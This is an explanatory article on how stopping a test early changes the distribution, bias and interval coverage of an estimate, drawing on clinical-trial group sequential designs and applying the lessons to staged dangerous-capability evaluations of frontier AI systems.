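# Stopping a test early: how it changes the distribution of the estimate, and what staged evaluations of frontier AI systems should report

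## Staged testing, early stopping and the meaning of a reported score

Early stopping means ending a test before it has gathered all the planned data, because the results so far seem to settle the matter. Medical researchers have done this for decades. They may end a drug trial at half its intended size because the drug is plainly working, or because the trial is unlikely to show that it works. Companies that build large AI systems now test them for dangerous abilities in a loosely similar way, starting with cheap tests and running expensive ones only if the cheap ones leave a doubt. In both cases, stopping early affects the reported size of the effect or ability and how far that figure might be from the truth.

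### What 61 successes in 100 attempts can tell

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports a test of language models controlling a simulated humanoid robot. The firm gave each model ten household and light industrial tasks, such as loading a dishwasher and playing a melody on a toy piano, and scored it on ten scenes per task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts.

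The 61% is an *estimate* of what readers care about, the system's underlying success rate, which is the share it would get right over an endless supply of attempts of the same kind. Nobody can observe that rate directly, so *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing AI evaluations, treats every evaluation as an experiment with a noisy result. Suppose that the true rate is 60% and that the attempts are independent. If the firm repeated the whole test many times, it might count 61 successes, then 57, then 66. The spread of values over all those repetitions is the *sampling distribution* of the estimate. Here it has a bell shape centred at 60%, and about 95% of repetitions would give between 51 and 69 successes.

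*Bias* is the gap between the average of that distribution and the true value. In this example it is zero. The *standard error* is the distribution's standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one test's estimate and the centre. Testers usually run a test only once, so they have to work out the standard error from the data in hand. For tasks that a system either passes or fails, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

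$$SE = \sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the observed share of successes and $n$ the number of attempts. With 0.61 and 100 it comes to 4.9 percentage points. A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 51.4% to 70.6%. The "95%" is a property of the procedure: it is the share of repeated tests in which the interval contains the true value, which statisticians call *coverage*. If the true rate is 60%, the interval contains it whenever the count lands between 51 and 69, so coverage is about 95%, as advertised.

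The assumption of independence matters a good deal. Astra succeeded in all 30 of its attempts at the piano, the abacus and the conveyor belt, while no model got a single item of laundry into the washing machine. Attempts at the same task evidently tend to succeed or fail together. Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for how closely the results within a group agree. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions about each passage, the clustered figure was three times the simple one. Astra's results imply a clustered standard error of at least 9 points, nearly double the simple figure, if the ten tasks are to stand for household and industrial work in general. (With only ten groups that is a rough number.)

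A standard error does not account for differences between a test and real-world conditions. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 steer a simulated robot, which brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The standard error gives an interval of 21% to 39%, which applies only to runs of that scenario. The researchers designed their experiments to bring out failures and warn that the results do not reflect real-world rates.

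### Why trials run in stages

All of these calculations also assume that the number of attempts is fixed in advance. In medicine it often is not. The statistician Pocock (1978) wrote in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* that cancer researchers generally thought it unethical, and very inefficient, to wait for every patient's result before drawing any conclusion. He surveyed 40 cancer trials. Investigators in 34 of them had specified the number of patients beforehand, yet in 33 they analysed the results while the trial was still running, commonly every four to six months. Such an analysis is called an *interim look*. A *stopping rule* specifies which interim results end the test and which let it continue. Of the 38 investigators who said whether they had a stopping rule, 22 did not.

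Pocock proposed making interim looks at the data a formal part of a trial's design. In a *group sequential design*, the investigators plan a small number of these looks and set a boundary for each, and the trial ends at the first look where the result crosses its boundary. By Pocock's calculation, a design with five equally spaced looks needs about 20% more patients than a fixed-size trial if it runs to the end, but on average it needs 31% fewer if the treatment has the effect the designers hoped for. With twenty looks, that average reduction rises only to 33%.

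Trials stop early for success (*efficacy*) or for lack of promise (*futility*), and *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a stroke trial of each kind. A Brazilian trial of thrombectomy, the mechanical removal of a clot, planned for 690 patients and stopped for efficacy. When 174 had completed follow-up, the odds of a better outcome on a disability scale were 2.24 times as high with the procedure as without it, and the result crossed the boundary for the first interim look. The other trial, SHINE, tested intensive control of blood sugar and stopped for futility at the fourth interim look, after enrolling 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients. Outcomes were favourable for 20.5% of patients under intensive control and 21.6% under standard control, so the remaining patients were very unlikely to produce a significant benefit.

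### What repeated looks do to the false positive rate

A trial needs special boundaries because, as the robot example shows, applying the ordinary significance test at each look and stopping when it comes out positive raises the chance of a false positive above the test's nominal rate.

Suppose the testers want to know whether the system's success rate differs from 50%. If the true rate were exactly 50%, the standard error for 100 attempts would be 5 percentage points, so 61 successes would be 2.2 standard errors away. Luck alone would produce a distance of at least 1.96 standard errors in 5% of tests. In a test "at the 5% level", the testers report a difference whenever the distance reaches 1.96 standard errors. If there is no real difference, they therefore have a 5% chance of reporting one anyway, which is called a *false positive*. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least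 as extreme as the one observed if there were no difference. For 2.2 standard errors, it is about 0.028.

If the testers instead check after every 20 attempts and stop the first time the distance passes 1.96, each check adds another chance of a false positive. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe published on the problem in 1969, and McPherson described it to doctors in a two-page note in 1974. Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount the history of that note in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Pocock's table gives the false positive rate for equally spaced checks of normally distributed data, each at the 5% level: 8% for two checks, 14% for five, 19% for ten, 25% for twenty and 53% for a thousand. With no limit on the number of checks, a false positive becomes certain.

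A higher figure for two looks is also in circulation. PANDA's *Group Sequential Design (GSD)*, an online guide to this kind of trial, gives 9.75%, which is $1 - 0.95^2$ and would be right if the two tests used separate data. But the second look includes everything from the first. If $Z_1$ is the distance from the null value, in standard errors, after the first half of the data, and $Z'$ is the same measure for the second half alone, the distance at the second look is

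$$Z_2 = (Z_1 + Z')/\sqrt{2}$$

and its correlation with $Z_1$ is about 0.71. Tests that overlap this much often go wrong together, which brings the chance of at least one error down to about 8%.

Early results are also unstable. Ciolino and her co-authors simulated a trial in which both treatments succeeded 30% of the time. With 143 patients in each arm, one arm was ahead by 16 successes by chance, and the difference was significant on an ordinary test (p = 0.042). At the full sample size, a lead of 16 successes was only 4.5 percentage points (p = 0.212).

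Stopping a test early for futility, meaning that it seems unlikely to find a difference, cannot raise the false positive rate because it can only remove chances to declare a difference. But it lowers the test's *power*, the chance of detecting a real difference. In the simulations of online experiments in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, unadjusted stopping for a difference pushed the false positive rate above 8% with two looks, while unadjusted stopping for futility brought it below 5% and left power far short of its 80% target.

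### The Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries

A staged test can avoid excess false positives by using a stricter threshold at each look, so that the chance of crossing any boundary by luck is 5% over the whole test. Many sets of boundaries do this. Pocock's uses the same threshold at every look, which with five looks is a p-value below 0.0158, or a distance of 2.41 standard errors from the null value. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary in 1979 that starts very high and falls as data accumulate. In the notation of *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*, the threshold at look $k$ is $c/\sqrt{I_k}$, where $I_k$ measures the information gathered by then and the constant $c$ is set to give the 5%.

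For each of the two rules, the table gives the number of successes the system would need at each of five looks in the robot test for the testers to stop and declare its success rate above 50%. The counts use the normal approximation.

| Attempts so far | Ordinary 5% test at every look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 16 | cannot stop |
| 40 | 27 | 28 | 31 |
| 60 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
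| 80 | 49 | 51 | 51 |
| 100 | 60 | 63 | 61 |

Counted in successes, the O'Brien-Fleming rule stops the test once the system has 11 more successes than half its attempts. It cannot stop the test after 20 attempts, because even a perfect record is then only 10 above half. At the last look it requires 61 successes, one more than the ordinary test. Pocock's rule, which is more lenient at the early looks, requires three more than the ordinary test. A system that reached the last look and finished with 61 successes would therefore pass under O'Brien-Fleming but fail under Pocock.

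Pocock's worked example of his own rule, a lymphoma trial with five looks, shows a drawback of the rule. At the last look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one drug combination and 23 of 67 on the other. The difference would have been significant at the 5% level in an ordinary test, but the p-value was above the rule's threshold of 0.0158, and Pocock judged the result interesting but inconclusive. According to Gluud and Thorlund, most trial statisticians favoured conservative boundaries such as O'Brien-Fleming's by the late 1990s or early 2000s.

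The boundary depends on the plan, so changing the plan moves it. PANDA describes a trial of the drug sabizabulin in patients in hospital with COVID-19, which had an O'Brien-Fleming boundary and one interim look, at 150 patients. Shortly before that look, with 198 patients already enrolled, the organisers cut the planned total from 300 to 210. The same 150 patients now made up 71% of the planned data instead of half, which raised the p-value threshold for stopping from 0.003 to 0.016, and the trial stopped for efficacy.

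### Staged evaluations of AI systems

A *staged evaluation* of a frontier AI system (one of the most capable models of its time) is a test run in steps, where the results of one step help decide whether the next takes place. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a typical order for a risk such as help with biological weapons. Developers first compare the new model's scores on quick automated benchmarks with those of an older model already judged safe. If this doesn't establish that the risk is low, they test for particular skills that experts consider bottlenecks, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. If no bottleneck remains, they may have novices act out much of the threat scenario, with and without the model, and measure the difference. The Forum adds that real assessments are often less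 orderly, with tests run in parallel or repeated. Procedures also vary between developers. Unlike a later look in a drug trial, which adds patients to the same measurement, a later stage in these evaluations is often a new and more expensive kind of test.

Stopping after the first stage because the model seems too weak to be dangerous is most like stopping a medical trial for futility. The error to worry about is then missing an ability that the model has. The Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries limit false positives, so they do not protect against this error, and a developer would need a separate limit on it. The developer may also publish only a verdict, such as "below the threshold", without the data behind it.

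Even a well-chosen boundary limits errors only in the decision, not in the estimate. Under Pocock's rule in the table, a robot test that stops at the first look with a favourable result has at least 16 successes in 20, so it reports a success rate of at least 80% even if the true rate is 60%. Stopping early changes the sampling distribution on which the ordinary standard error and interval rely. Ciolino and her co-authors warn that stopping for futility may bias the estimate in the other direction, towards no effect. They find some reassurance in the Brazilian stroke trial, where the odds ratio moved only from 2.24 to 2.28 when the analysis included all 221 patients enrolled by the time recruitment ended. That reassurance is weak, because most of the 221 were the patients whose results had triggered the stop. When a sound rule has justified stopping a test early, what should the report say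 about the size of the effect and its uncertainty?

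## Theory: how an early look changes the distribution of an estimate

The statisticians Sergey Tarima and Nancy Flournoy have worked out the full sampling distribution of an estimate under a stopping rule. The inflated scores of robot tests that stop after 20 attempts are one example of how such a rule changes the distribution. An example with only two measurements illustrates most of their result.

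### Two measurements and the pairs that cannot occur

Tarima and Flournoy (2021), in *Most Powerful Test Sequences with Early Stopping Options*, start with two independent measurements, $X_1$ and $X_2$, of an unknown quantity $\theta$. Each has a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation 1. The experimenter always takes the first measurement, but takes the second only if $X_1$ is below 2.18. The estimate of $\theta$ is the average of whatever data there are:

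$$\hat\theta = \begin{cases} X_1 & \text{if } X_1 \ge 2.18 \\ (X_1+X_2)/2 & \text{if } X_1 < 2.18 \end{cases}$$

If the experimenter always took both measurements, any pair of numbers could occur, so the possible results would fill a plane. The average of the two measurements would have a normal distribution around $\theta$. Under the stopping rule, the part of the plane where $x_1$ is 2.18 or more is empty. For example, the pair (2.5, 0.4) cannot occur, because the experimenter stops after measuring 2.5.

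Tarima and Flournoy insist that these second values are impossible and not merely missing. When a patient moves away before a follow-up visit, the value is missing: the plan called for it, and an analyst may try to fill it in. After a first measurement of 2.5, the plan itself rules out a second. What remains is the *adapted sample space*, the set of data sequences that can occur once the rule is in force:

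$$\mathcal{T} = \{x_1 \ge 2.18\} \;\cup\; \{(x_1, x_2) : x_1 < 2.18\}$$

The set of possible results consists of single numbers that are at least 2.18 and pairs whose first number is below 2.18. The stopping stage $D$ is 1 for the single numbers and 2 for the pairs. $D$ is random because it depends on the measurement $X_1$.

The excluded pairs matter because they all begin with a high measurement. With a fixed sample of two, a very high first measurement usually comes before a more ordinary second one, and averaging moves the estimate back towards $\theta$. The rule prevents this correction by stopping the test after a high first measurement, so the full error remains in the final estimate. A low first measurement is still averaged with a second, which halves the contribution of its error.

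### One density for each stopping stage

A *density* is a curve whose area over any range gives the probability of a result in that range. Here $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and $\Phi(x)$ is the area under it to the left of $x$.

Among experiments that stop after one measurement, $X_1$ follows only the part of its bell curve from 2.18 upwards. The area of that part is the probability of stopping, $1-\Phi(2.18-\theta)$. A density must have a total area of 1, so one divides by this probability:

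$$f(x \mid D=1) = \frac{\phi(x-\theta)}{1-\Phi(2.18-\theta)}, \qquad x \ge 2.18$$

The result is a *truncated distribution*, a curve with one side cut off and the rest scaled up to fill the gap.

When the experiment continues, $X_1$ follows the other part of the bell curve, below 2.18, while $X_2$ has a complete bell curve of its own. Their average equals $m$ whenever the second measurement is $2m - x_1$. Adding up the probabilities over every first measurement that lets the experiment continue gives

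$$f(m \mid D=2) = \frac{1}{\Phi(2.18-\theta)} \int_{-\infty}^{2.18} 2\,\phi(x_1-\theta)\,\phi(2m-x_1-\theta)\,dx_1$$

The factor of 2 appears because the average moves only half as far as the second measurement does. This curve has no sharp edge, because an experiment that continued can still end with an average above 2.18 if the second measurement is high enough.

The distribution of the estimate over all repetitions combines the two curves, each weighted by how often the experiment ends at that stage:

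$$f(m) = \Pr(D=1)\,f(m \mid D=1) + \Pr(D=2)\,f(m \mid D=2)$$

With $K$ stages, the sum has $K$ terms. Statisticians call such a distribution a *mixture*. One can sample from it by first drawing the stopping stage at random and then drawing a value from that stage's distribution.

A mixture of this kind can look very different from a bell curve. If $\theta$ is exactly 2.18, half of all experiments stop after one measurement. The combined density then jumps from 0.28 just below 2.18 to 0.68 just above it, because stopped experiments contribute estimates only from 2.18 upward. The ordinary standard error and the multiplier 1.96 both assume a curve without that jump.

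The argument does not require normally distributed data. Tarima and Flournoy (2023), in their conference slides *Group Sequential Tests*, apply it to the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. Their test stops after 46 observations if the estimate of the distribution's centre exceeds about 1.42, and otherwise takes 138 more. The estimate again follows a mixture of two distributions, one for each stage.

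### Armitage's recursion

For a test with five looks, writing out the last term of the mixture directly means integrating over the results of all four earlier looks at once. The 1969 paper by Armitage, McPherson and Rowe supplied a way to do it one look at a time. Let $S_k$ be the running total of the data at look $k$, and let $g_k(s)$ be the density of reaching look $k$ with a total of $s$. Then $g_1$ is the ordinary density of the first batch's total, and for each later look

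$$g_k(s) = \int_{C_{k-1}} g_{k-1}(u)\, f_k(s-u)\, du$$

where $C_{k-1}$ is the set of totals at which the test continues past look $k-1$, and $f_k$ is the density of the total of the new batch alone.

To get from the curve at each look to the curve at the next, we remove the part beyond the boundary and spread out the rest by the random variation of the next batch. The area removed at each look is the probability of stopping there. The area under $g_k$ is the probability of reaching look $k$. Because this area is less than 1 after the first look, statisticians call $g_k$ a *sub-density*. Dividing $g_k$ by its area gives a proper density.

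Pocock's boundary for two equally spaced looks is 2.18 standard errors at each look. If there is no real effect, 1.5% of tests exceed the boundary at the first look and stop. The second batch of data adds random variation to the estimates from the remaining 98.5%, and 1.0% of the original tests then exceed 2.18. The total chance of a false positive in one direction is therefore 2.5%, which is the rate the boundary allows. The same recursion with an ordinary 5% test at every look gives the inflated error rates that Pocock tabulated.

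Standard trial software uses Armitage's recursion, so its boundaries already account for the truncation. Tarima and Flournoy also prove that, for a wide class of distributions, the usual tests remain the most powerful available under any given division of the allowed error among the looks. They object to the analysis after the test stops, in which many researchers go back to treating the estimate as normally distributed.

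### The bias in a two-stage Pocock design

How much the mixture matters depends on the design. Tarima and Flournoy (2019), in *Effect of Interim Adaptations in Group Sequential Designs*, work with the two-look Pocock test. The testers collect 100 observations, each with standard deviation 1, and compute $Z_1 = \sqrt{100}\,\bar X_1$, where $\bar X_1$ is the sample mean. They stop if $Z_1$ exceeds 2.18, which happens when the mean exceeds 0.218. Otherwise they collect another 100 observations and report the mean of all 200. (The threshold at the second look affects the verdict but not the estimate, since the test ends there in any case.)

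If the robot test were the first half of such a design, with 50% as the null value, Astra's result of 2.2 standard errors would be just enough to stop the test.

The average error has an exact formula. Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the sizes of the two batches and $c_1$ the boundary, and let

$$a = c_1 - \sqrt{n_1}\,\theta$$

be the distance from the true value to the boundary, in standard errors of the first batch. A standard normal variable has an average of $\phi(a)/(1-\Phi(a))$ when it lies above $a$ and of $-\phi(a)/\Phi(a)$ when it lies below. So among tests that stop at the first look the average error is

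$$b_1 = \frac{\phi(a)}{\sqrt{n_1}\,(1-\Phi(a))}$$

Among tests that continue, the first batch is too low on average, while the second batch has no bias because nothing has filtered it. Pooling the two batches dilutes the error of the first:

$$b_2 = -\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}\cdot\frac{\phi(a)}{\sqrt{n_1}\,\Phi(a)}$$

These are the two *conditional biases*. To get the *overall bias*, weight each by the probability of its stage, which is $1-\Phi(a)$ for stopping and $\Phi(a)$ for continuing. The weights cancel the denominators:

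$$b = \frac{\phi(a)}{\sqrt{n_1}} - \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}\cdot\frac{\phi(a)}{\sqrt{n_1}} = \frac{n_2}{n_1+n_2}\cdot\frac{\phi(c_1-\sqrt{n_1}\,\theta)}{\sqrt{n_1}}$$

The overall bias is positive because later data dilute only the low errors. It is largest when the true value sits exactly on the boundary, where $\phi(0)$ is about 0.4. So it never exceeds 0.4 standard errors of the first batch, however large the second batch is. For the design with two batches of 100, the formulas give these values:

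| True mean | Tests that stop early | Average error, early stops | Average error, full-length tests | Average error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | +0.253 | −0.002 | +0.002 |
| 0.1 | 11.9% | +0.167 | −0.011 | +0.010 |
| 0.218 | 50.0% | +0.080 | −0.040 | +0.020 |
| 0.3 | 79.4% | +0.036 | −0.069 | +0.014 |

Tarima and Flournoy checked two of these cases by simulating 100,000 tests. With the true mean at the boundary, they found average errors of 0.0796 for tests that stopped early and −0.0398 for full-length tests. With a true mean of zero, the average errors were 0.2524 and −0.0017. Their table labels the boundary case $\theta = 2.18$, which is the boundary's position on the scale of $Z_1$, but the figures fit $\theta = 0.218$. If the true mean were 2.18, the first batch would come out about 21.8 standard errors above zero, practically every test would stop after that batch,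 and there would be almost no bias.

An overall bias of 0.020 is small, a fifth of the first batch's standard error of 0.1. In a pass/fail test with success rates near 50%, where a single attempt has a standard deviation of about 0.5, this bias would be one percentage point. The bias can be much larger among tests that stop early. When there is no effect, their mean estimate is about 0.25. For a robot with a true success rate of 50%, the average estimate from the rare tests that stopped after 100 attempts would be about 62%.

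Those early estimates are also deceptively consistent. In the simulation with no effect, their standard deviation was 0.032, about a third of each test's reported standard error. Someone who gathered several early-stopped tests of a useless treatment would find closely matching effect estimates of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

The last row of the table shows the reverse problem, underestimation. When the true mean is 0.3, most tests rightly stop at the first look and overestimate by only 0.036 on average. The remaining fifth continue to the end because their first batch happened to come out low, and they underestimate by an average of 0.069, about one standard error of a 200-observation mean. Tarima and Flournoy (2022), in *The Cost of Sequential Adaptation and the Lower Bound*, note that the bias is smaller when the interim decision was right. This is little help to the reader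 of a single report, who would need to know the true value to tell whether the decision was right.

### Coverage

The naive 95% interval after an early stop extends 0.196 on either side of the sample mean. A test stops early only when the sample mean is above 0.218, so the whole interval lies above 0.022. If the true mean is zero, none of these intervals contains it, so coverage among early stops is 0%.

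With a true mean of 0.1, the interval contains the truth if the sample mean lies between 0.218, the lowest value that stops the test, and 0.296. That happens in 9.4% of all tests. Since 11.9% of tests stop early, coverage among them is 9.4/11.9, or 79%. In general, as long as $a$ lies between −1.96 and 1.96, coverage among early stops is

$$\frac{\Phi(1.96)-\Phi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)}$$

The same reasoning gives the coverage among full-length tests, but it requires numerical integration. The overall coverage is the weighted average of the coverage among tests stopped early and the coverage among full-length tests.

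| True mean | Coverage, early stops | Coverage, full-length tests | Coverage, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| 0.1 | 79.0% | 96.4% | 94.3% |
| 0.218 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.3 | 96.9% | 89.5% | 95.3% |

When the true mean is 0.218, the table of biases shows that estimates from early stops are 0.08 too high on average, yet their intervals have exactly 95% coverage. This happens because the stopping boundary equals the true mean, so it excludes every estimate that is too low. The excluded results include the 2.5% whose intervals would have lain entirely below the truth. The 2.5% whose intervals lie entirely above it remain, and they make up 5% of the early stops, which are half of all results. The intervals miss the truth as often as they should, but every miss is too high. Good coverage alone therefore does not show that an estimate is unbiased.

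Overall coverage hardly changes in any row, because it weights each stage by how often tests end there. A stage where 1.5% of tests end can lower overall coverage by at most about 1.4 percentage points, even if every interval from that stage is wrong. The same procedure can therefore have 94% coverage for someone who sees every result and 0% for someone who sees only the tests that stopped early on a treatment that does nothing. Statisticians disagree about which average, if either, a report should use.

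### Simulated trials with other boundaries

Robertson, Burnett and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs II*, tested an O'Brien-Fleming boundary, which is stricter than Pocock's at the first look and so might be expected to do less damage. They modelled their simulations on MUSEC, a trial that compared cannabis extract with placebo for muscle stiffness in multiple sclerosis. In the real trial, the difference between the groups at the interim look was 2.54 standard errors, below the boundary of 2.80, so the trial continued.

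The researchers simulated 100,000 such trials, using the success rates observed in MUSEC (15.7% on placebo and 29.4% on the extract) as the true rates. About 31% of the trials stopped at the first look. The naive interval contained the true difference in 94.5% of all trials, 90.7% of those that stopped early and 96.2% of those that continued. Part of the small overall shortfall in coverage comes from the normal approximation to yes-or-no outcomes, not from stopping. Among the trials that stopped early, every interval that missed the true difference lay above it.

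When Robertson and colleagues raised the true success rate on the extract to 37.4%, only 24% of trials continued, and coverage among those fell to 89.7%. Over a wider range of success rates, coverage could drop below 50% among trials that stopped early and below 70% among those that continued. Coverage after each decision was lowest where that decision was rarest. This agrees with the calculation for Pocock's design, where naive intervals are least reliable after a surprising decision to stop or continue.

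A stricter boundary makes misleading early stops rarer but more extreme, because the observed effect must be larger to cross it. It therefore improves the averages over all trials more than it helps someone reading a trial that stopped early.

Neither of these designs stops for futility. Pan, Charu and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Inference for Secondary Outcomes Based on the Testing Result*, simulated a trial that could stop at its single interim look in either direction. They measured effects in units of the standard error at that look and set the true effect at 0.75. The trial stopped for futility if the interim estimate was below 0.5 and for efficacy if it was above 2.5. Their million simulated trials ended in four ways:

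| How the trial ended | Share of trials | Coverage of naive 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early, for futility | 40.1% | 93.7% |
| Early, for efficacy | 4.0% | 37.4% |
| At the final analysis, not significant | 42.8% | 99.8% |
| At the final analysis, significant | 13.1% | 89.4% |

Overall coverage was 93.5%, but among positive trials, early or late, 77.2% of the intervals contained the true effect. Pan and colleagues argue that readers commonly look only at positive trials, since anyone planning a follow-up study is likely to start from a positive result.

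The futility row applies to a safety evaluation that ends when the model appears weak. The formula for a truncated normal distribution gives an average estimate of about −0.2 in these trials, when the true effect is +0.75. The typical report after a futility stop thus has the wrong sign and is off by nearly a full standard error. The intervals are wide enough to contain the true effect 93.7% of the time, so a report that gives the interval is still of some use. A report that gives only the estimate suggests that there is no effect.

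### What happens as the sample grows

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent observations is approximately normal, whatever the distribution of the individual observations. After early stopping, even with a large sample, whether the estimate is approximately normal depends on how large the true effect is relative to the standard error.

Suppose first that the true effect is a fixed positive number, such as 0.1, and that the testers make both batches larger. The average of $Z_1$ is $\sqrt{n_1}\,\theta$, which grows without limit, while the boundary stays at 2.18. With 100 observations in each batch, 12% of tests stop at the first look. With 1,000, 84% do, and with 10,000, practically 100% do. In the limit, the second stage never happens and the boundary cuts off a negligible part of the distribution. The mixture *degenerates* to a single term, an ordinary normal distribution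 around the true value, and the naive interval is correct.

Now suppose instead that the true effect shrinks as the sample grows, so that $\theta = h/\sqrt{n_1}$ for some constant $h$. Statisticians call this a *local alternative*. The average of $Z_1$ is then $h$ at every sample size, and the boundary cuts the distribution at the same place. Let $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ be independent standard normal variables, one for each batch. For two batches of equal size, the error of the estimate, divided by its naive standard error, approaches

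$$T = \begin{cases} \xi_1 & \text{if } \xi_1 > c_1 - h \\ (\xi_1+\xi_2)/\sqrt{2} & \text{if } \xi_1 \le c_1 - h \end{cases}$$

This is the two-measurement example again, and the distribution does not depend on the sample size. Tarima and Flournoy simulated it with one observation per stage and with 100, and the histograms are almost identical.

The bias does shrink in absolute terms. With batches of 10,000 and a true mean of 0.0218, estimates from tests that stop early are too high by 0.008 on average, instead of 0.080. But the standard error also falls to a tenth, so the bias is just as large relative to it, and coverage is unchanged. The same result covers an effect of exactly zero, where $h = 0$. Under this boundary, 1.5% of tests of a treatment with no effect stop early, however large the batches are, and none of their naive intervals contains zero.

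Local alternatives let the true effect depend on the sample size, even though a drug's real effect does not shrink as more patients take it. Tarima and Flournoy defend them as a description of how people plan experiments. Researchers use small samples to look for large effects and large samples to look for small ones, and nobody designs a trial to have a 100% chance of success. A planned sample is usually just big enough to put the expected result a few standard errors from zero. An interim look is worth having only when its outcome is in doubt, and in that case the mixture applies.

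So the fixed-effect result is reassuring only for effects far beyond the boundary. Suppose the boundary at the first look is 2.18 standard errors from zero. If the estimate is 12 standard errors from zero, the rule would have stopped the test on almost any repetition, and the naive analysis is fine. If the estimate is 2.3 standard errors from zero, truncation could account for much of the reported effect. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to know how far the estimate was from the boundary as well as the number of observations.

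The same division appears in experiments that adapt without stopping early. *Assumption-lean weak limits and tests for two-stage adaptive experiments* (Niu and Ren, 2025) studies designs in which the first stage determines how many later participants receive each of two treatments. In its simulations, the estimated difference between the treatments is strongly skewed when they are equally good and nearly normal when one is much better. The paper proves that the shape changes gradually between these cases, depending on how the true difference compares with $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the total sample size. *Asymptotic Representations for Sequential Decisions, Adaptive Experiments, and Batched Bandits* (Hirano and Porter, 2023) gives a general theory of limiting distributions for experiments with any fixed number of batches, again for effects that shrink as the sample grows.

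## Theory and simulation: corrected estimates, corrected intervals and their cost

The bias of an estimate after early stopping depends on the true value, which the testers do not know. Statisticians have devised several ways to correct for the bias anyway, and the results differ widely. In the two-look Pocock design used earlier, testers take 100 observations with standard deviation 1, stop if the mean exceeds 0.218, and otherwise take 100 more. Suppose one test stops at the first look with a mean of 0.25, and another runs to full length and ends with a mean of 0.15.

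| Estimate | Early stop, mean 0.25 | Full-length test, mean 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| Bias-adjusted (Whitehead) | 0.230 | 0.136 |
| Unbiased (Rao-Blackwell) | 0.250 | 0.129 |
| Median-unbiased | 0.250 | 0.144 |
| Conditional maximum likelihood | −0.035 | 0.178 |
| Penalised likelihood | 0.120 | 0.178 |

For the test that stopped early, two of the five corrections leave the estimate unchanged, and one turns a clear positive effect into a slightly negative one. For the full-length test, some corrections raise the estimate and others lower it.

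### Subtracting the overall bias

Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues (2021), in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I*, reviewed 145 papers on corrected estimates. Many of them build on a proposal that John Whitehead made in 1986, which is to subtract the overall bias from the naive estimate $\hat\theta$. Whitehead evaluates the bias at the corrected value itself:

$$\tilde\theta = \hat\theta - b(\tilde\theta)$$

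In this design the bias is $b(\theta) = 0.05\,\phi(2.18-10\theta)$. At 0.25 it is 0.019, and subtracting this from 0.25 gives a first corrected value of 0.231. At 0.231 the bias is 0.020, and subtracting that from the original 0.25 gives 0.230. Further rounds do not change this value. A simpler version of the method stops after the first round.

The correction is small because the overall bias in this design never exceeds 0.02. It does little to reduce the average error of 0.25 when a test of a useless treatment stops early.

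The bias-adjusted estimate also depends on the planned size of the second batch, even if the test stops before that batch is collected. If the testers had planned a second batch of 900 observations instead of 100, the same early stop at 0.25 would give a bias-adjusted estimate of 0.214. Anyone applying the method to a published result therefore needs to know the planned size.

Practice varies on whether to adjust estimates from trials that stop early. In its simulations, *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2022) sets the bias-adjusted estimate equal to the naive one whenever a trial stops at the first look, on the grounds that the first-look estimate has no overall bias. That is true only if the average includes first-look results from trials that continued, and not adjusting the early stops leaves part of the bias in place. With a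 true effect of 0.18, 65% of the simulated trials stopped early. The naive estimate averaged 0.184 and the adjusted one 0.183.

When a design is too complicated for a bias formula, testers can use a *parametric bootstrap*. They simulate the whole design many times, including the stopping rule, with the naive estimate as the true value. They then subtract the average error in the simulations from the naive estimate. The 2021 review notes that essentially the same procedure works for many stopping rules.

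### Why the unbiased estimate ignores an early stop

The mean of the first 100 observations is unbiased over all tests, because every test collects that batch in full, but it ignores the second batch. We can use both batches by replacing the first-batch mean with its average over all the data sets that would have led to the same stopping stage and final mean. By the Rao-Blackwell theorem, the result is still unbiased and varies less from test to test.

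After an early stop, the first-batch mean is the final mean, so there is nothing to average and the estimate stays at 0.25. In the full-length test that ended at 0.15, the first batch could have had various means. Without a stopping rule they would follow a bell curve around 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.0707. The rule removes everything above 0.218, which is 0.962 of those standard deviations above the centre, and the average of the rest is

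$$0.15 - 0.0707\cdot\frac{\phi(0.962)}{\Phi(0.962)} = 0.129$$

The correction removes the overall bias by making estimates from full-length tests worse. These estimates already tend to be too low, and the correction lowers them further until they balance the overestimates from early stops. When the true mean is 0.218, naive estimates from full-length tests are 0.040 too low on average. The corrected ones are 0.080 too low, which exactly offsets the estimates from early stops that are 0.080 too high.

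The 2022 study by Robertson and colleagues shows the same pattern in simulations based on MUSEC, a trial of cannabis extract for muscle stiffness. With a true effect of 0.14, the estimate averaged 0.197 in trials that stopped early. In trials that continued, the naive estimate averaged 0.113 and the unbiased one 0.106. James Troendle and Kai Yu objected to such unbiased estimates in 1999, arguing that a scientist who knows when the trial stopped gains little from an estimate being unbiased on average across all stopping times.

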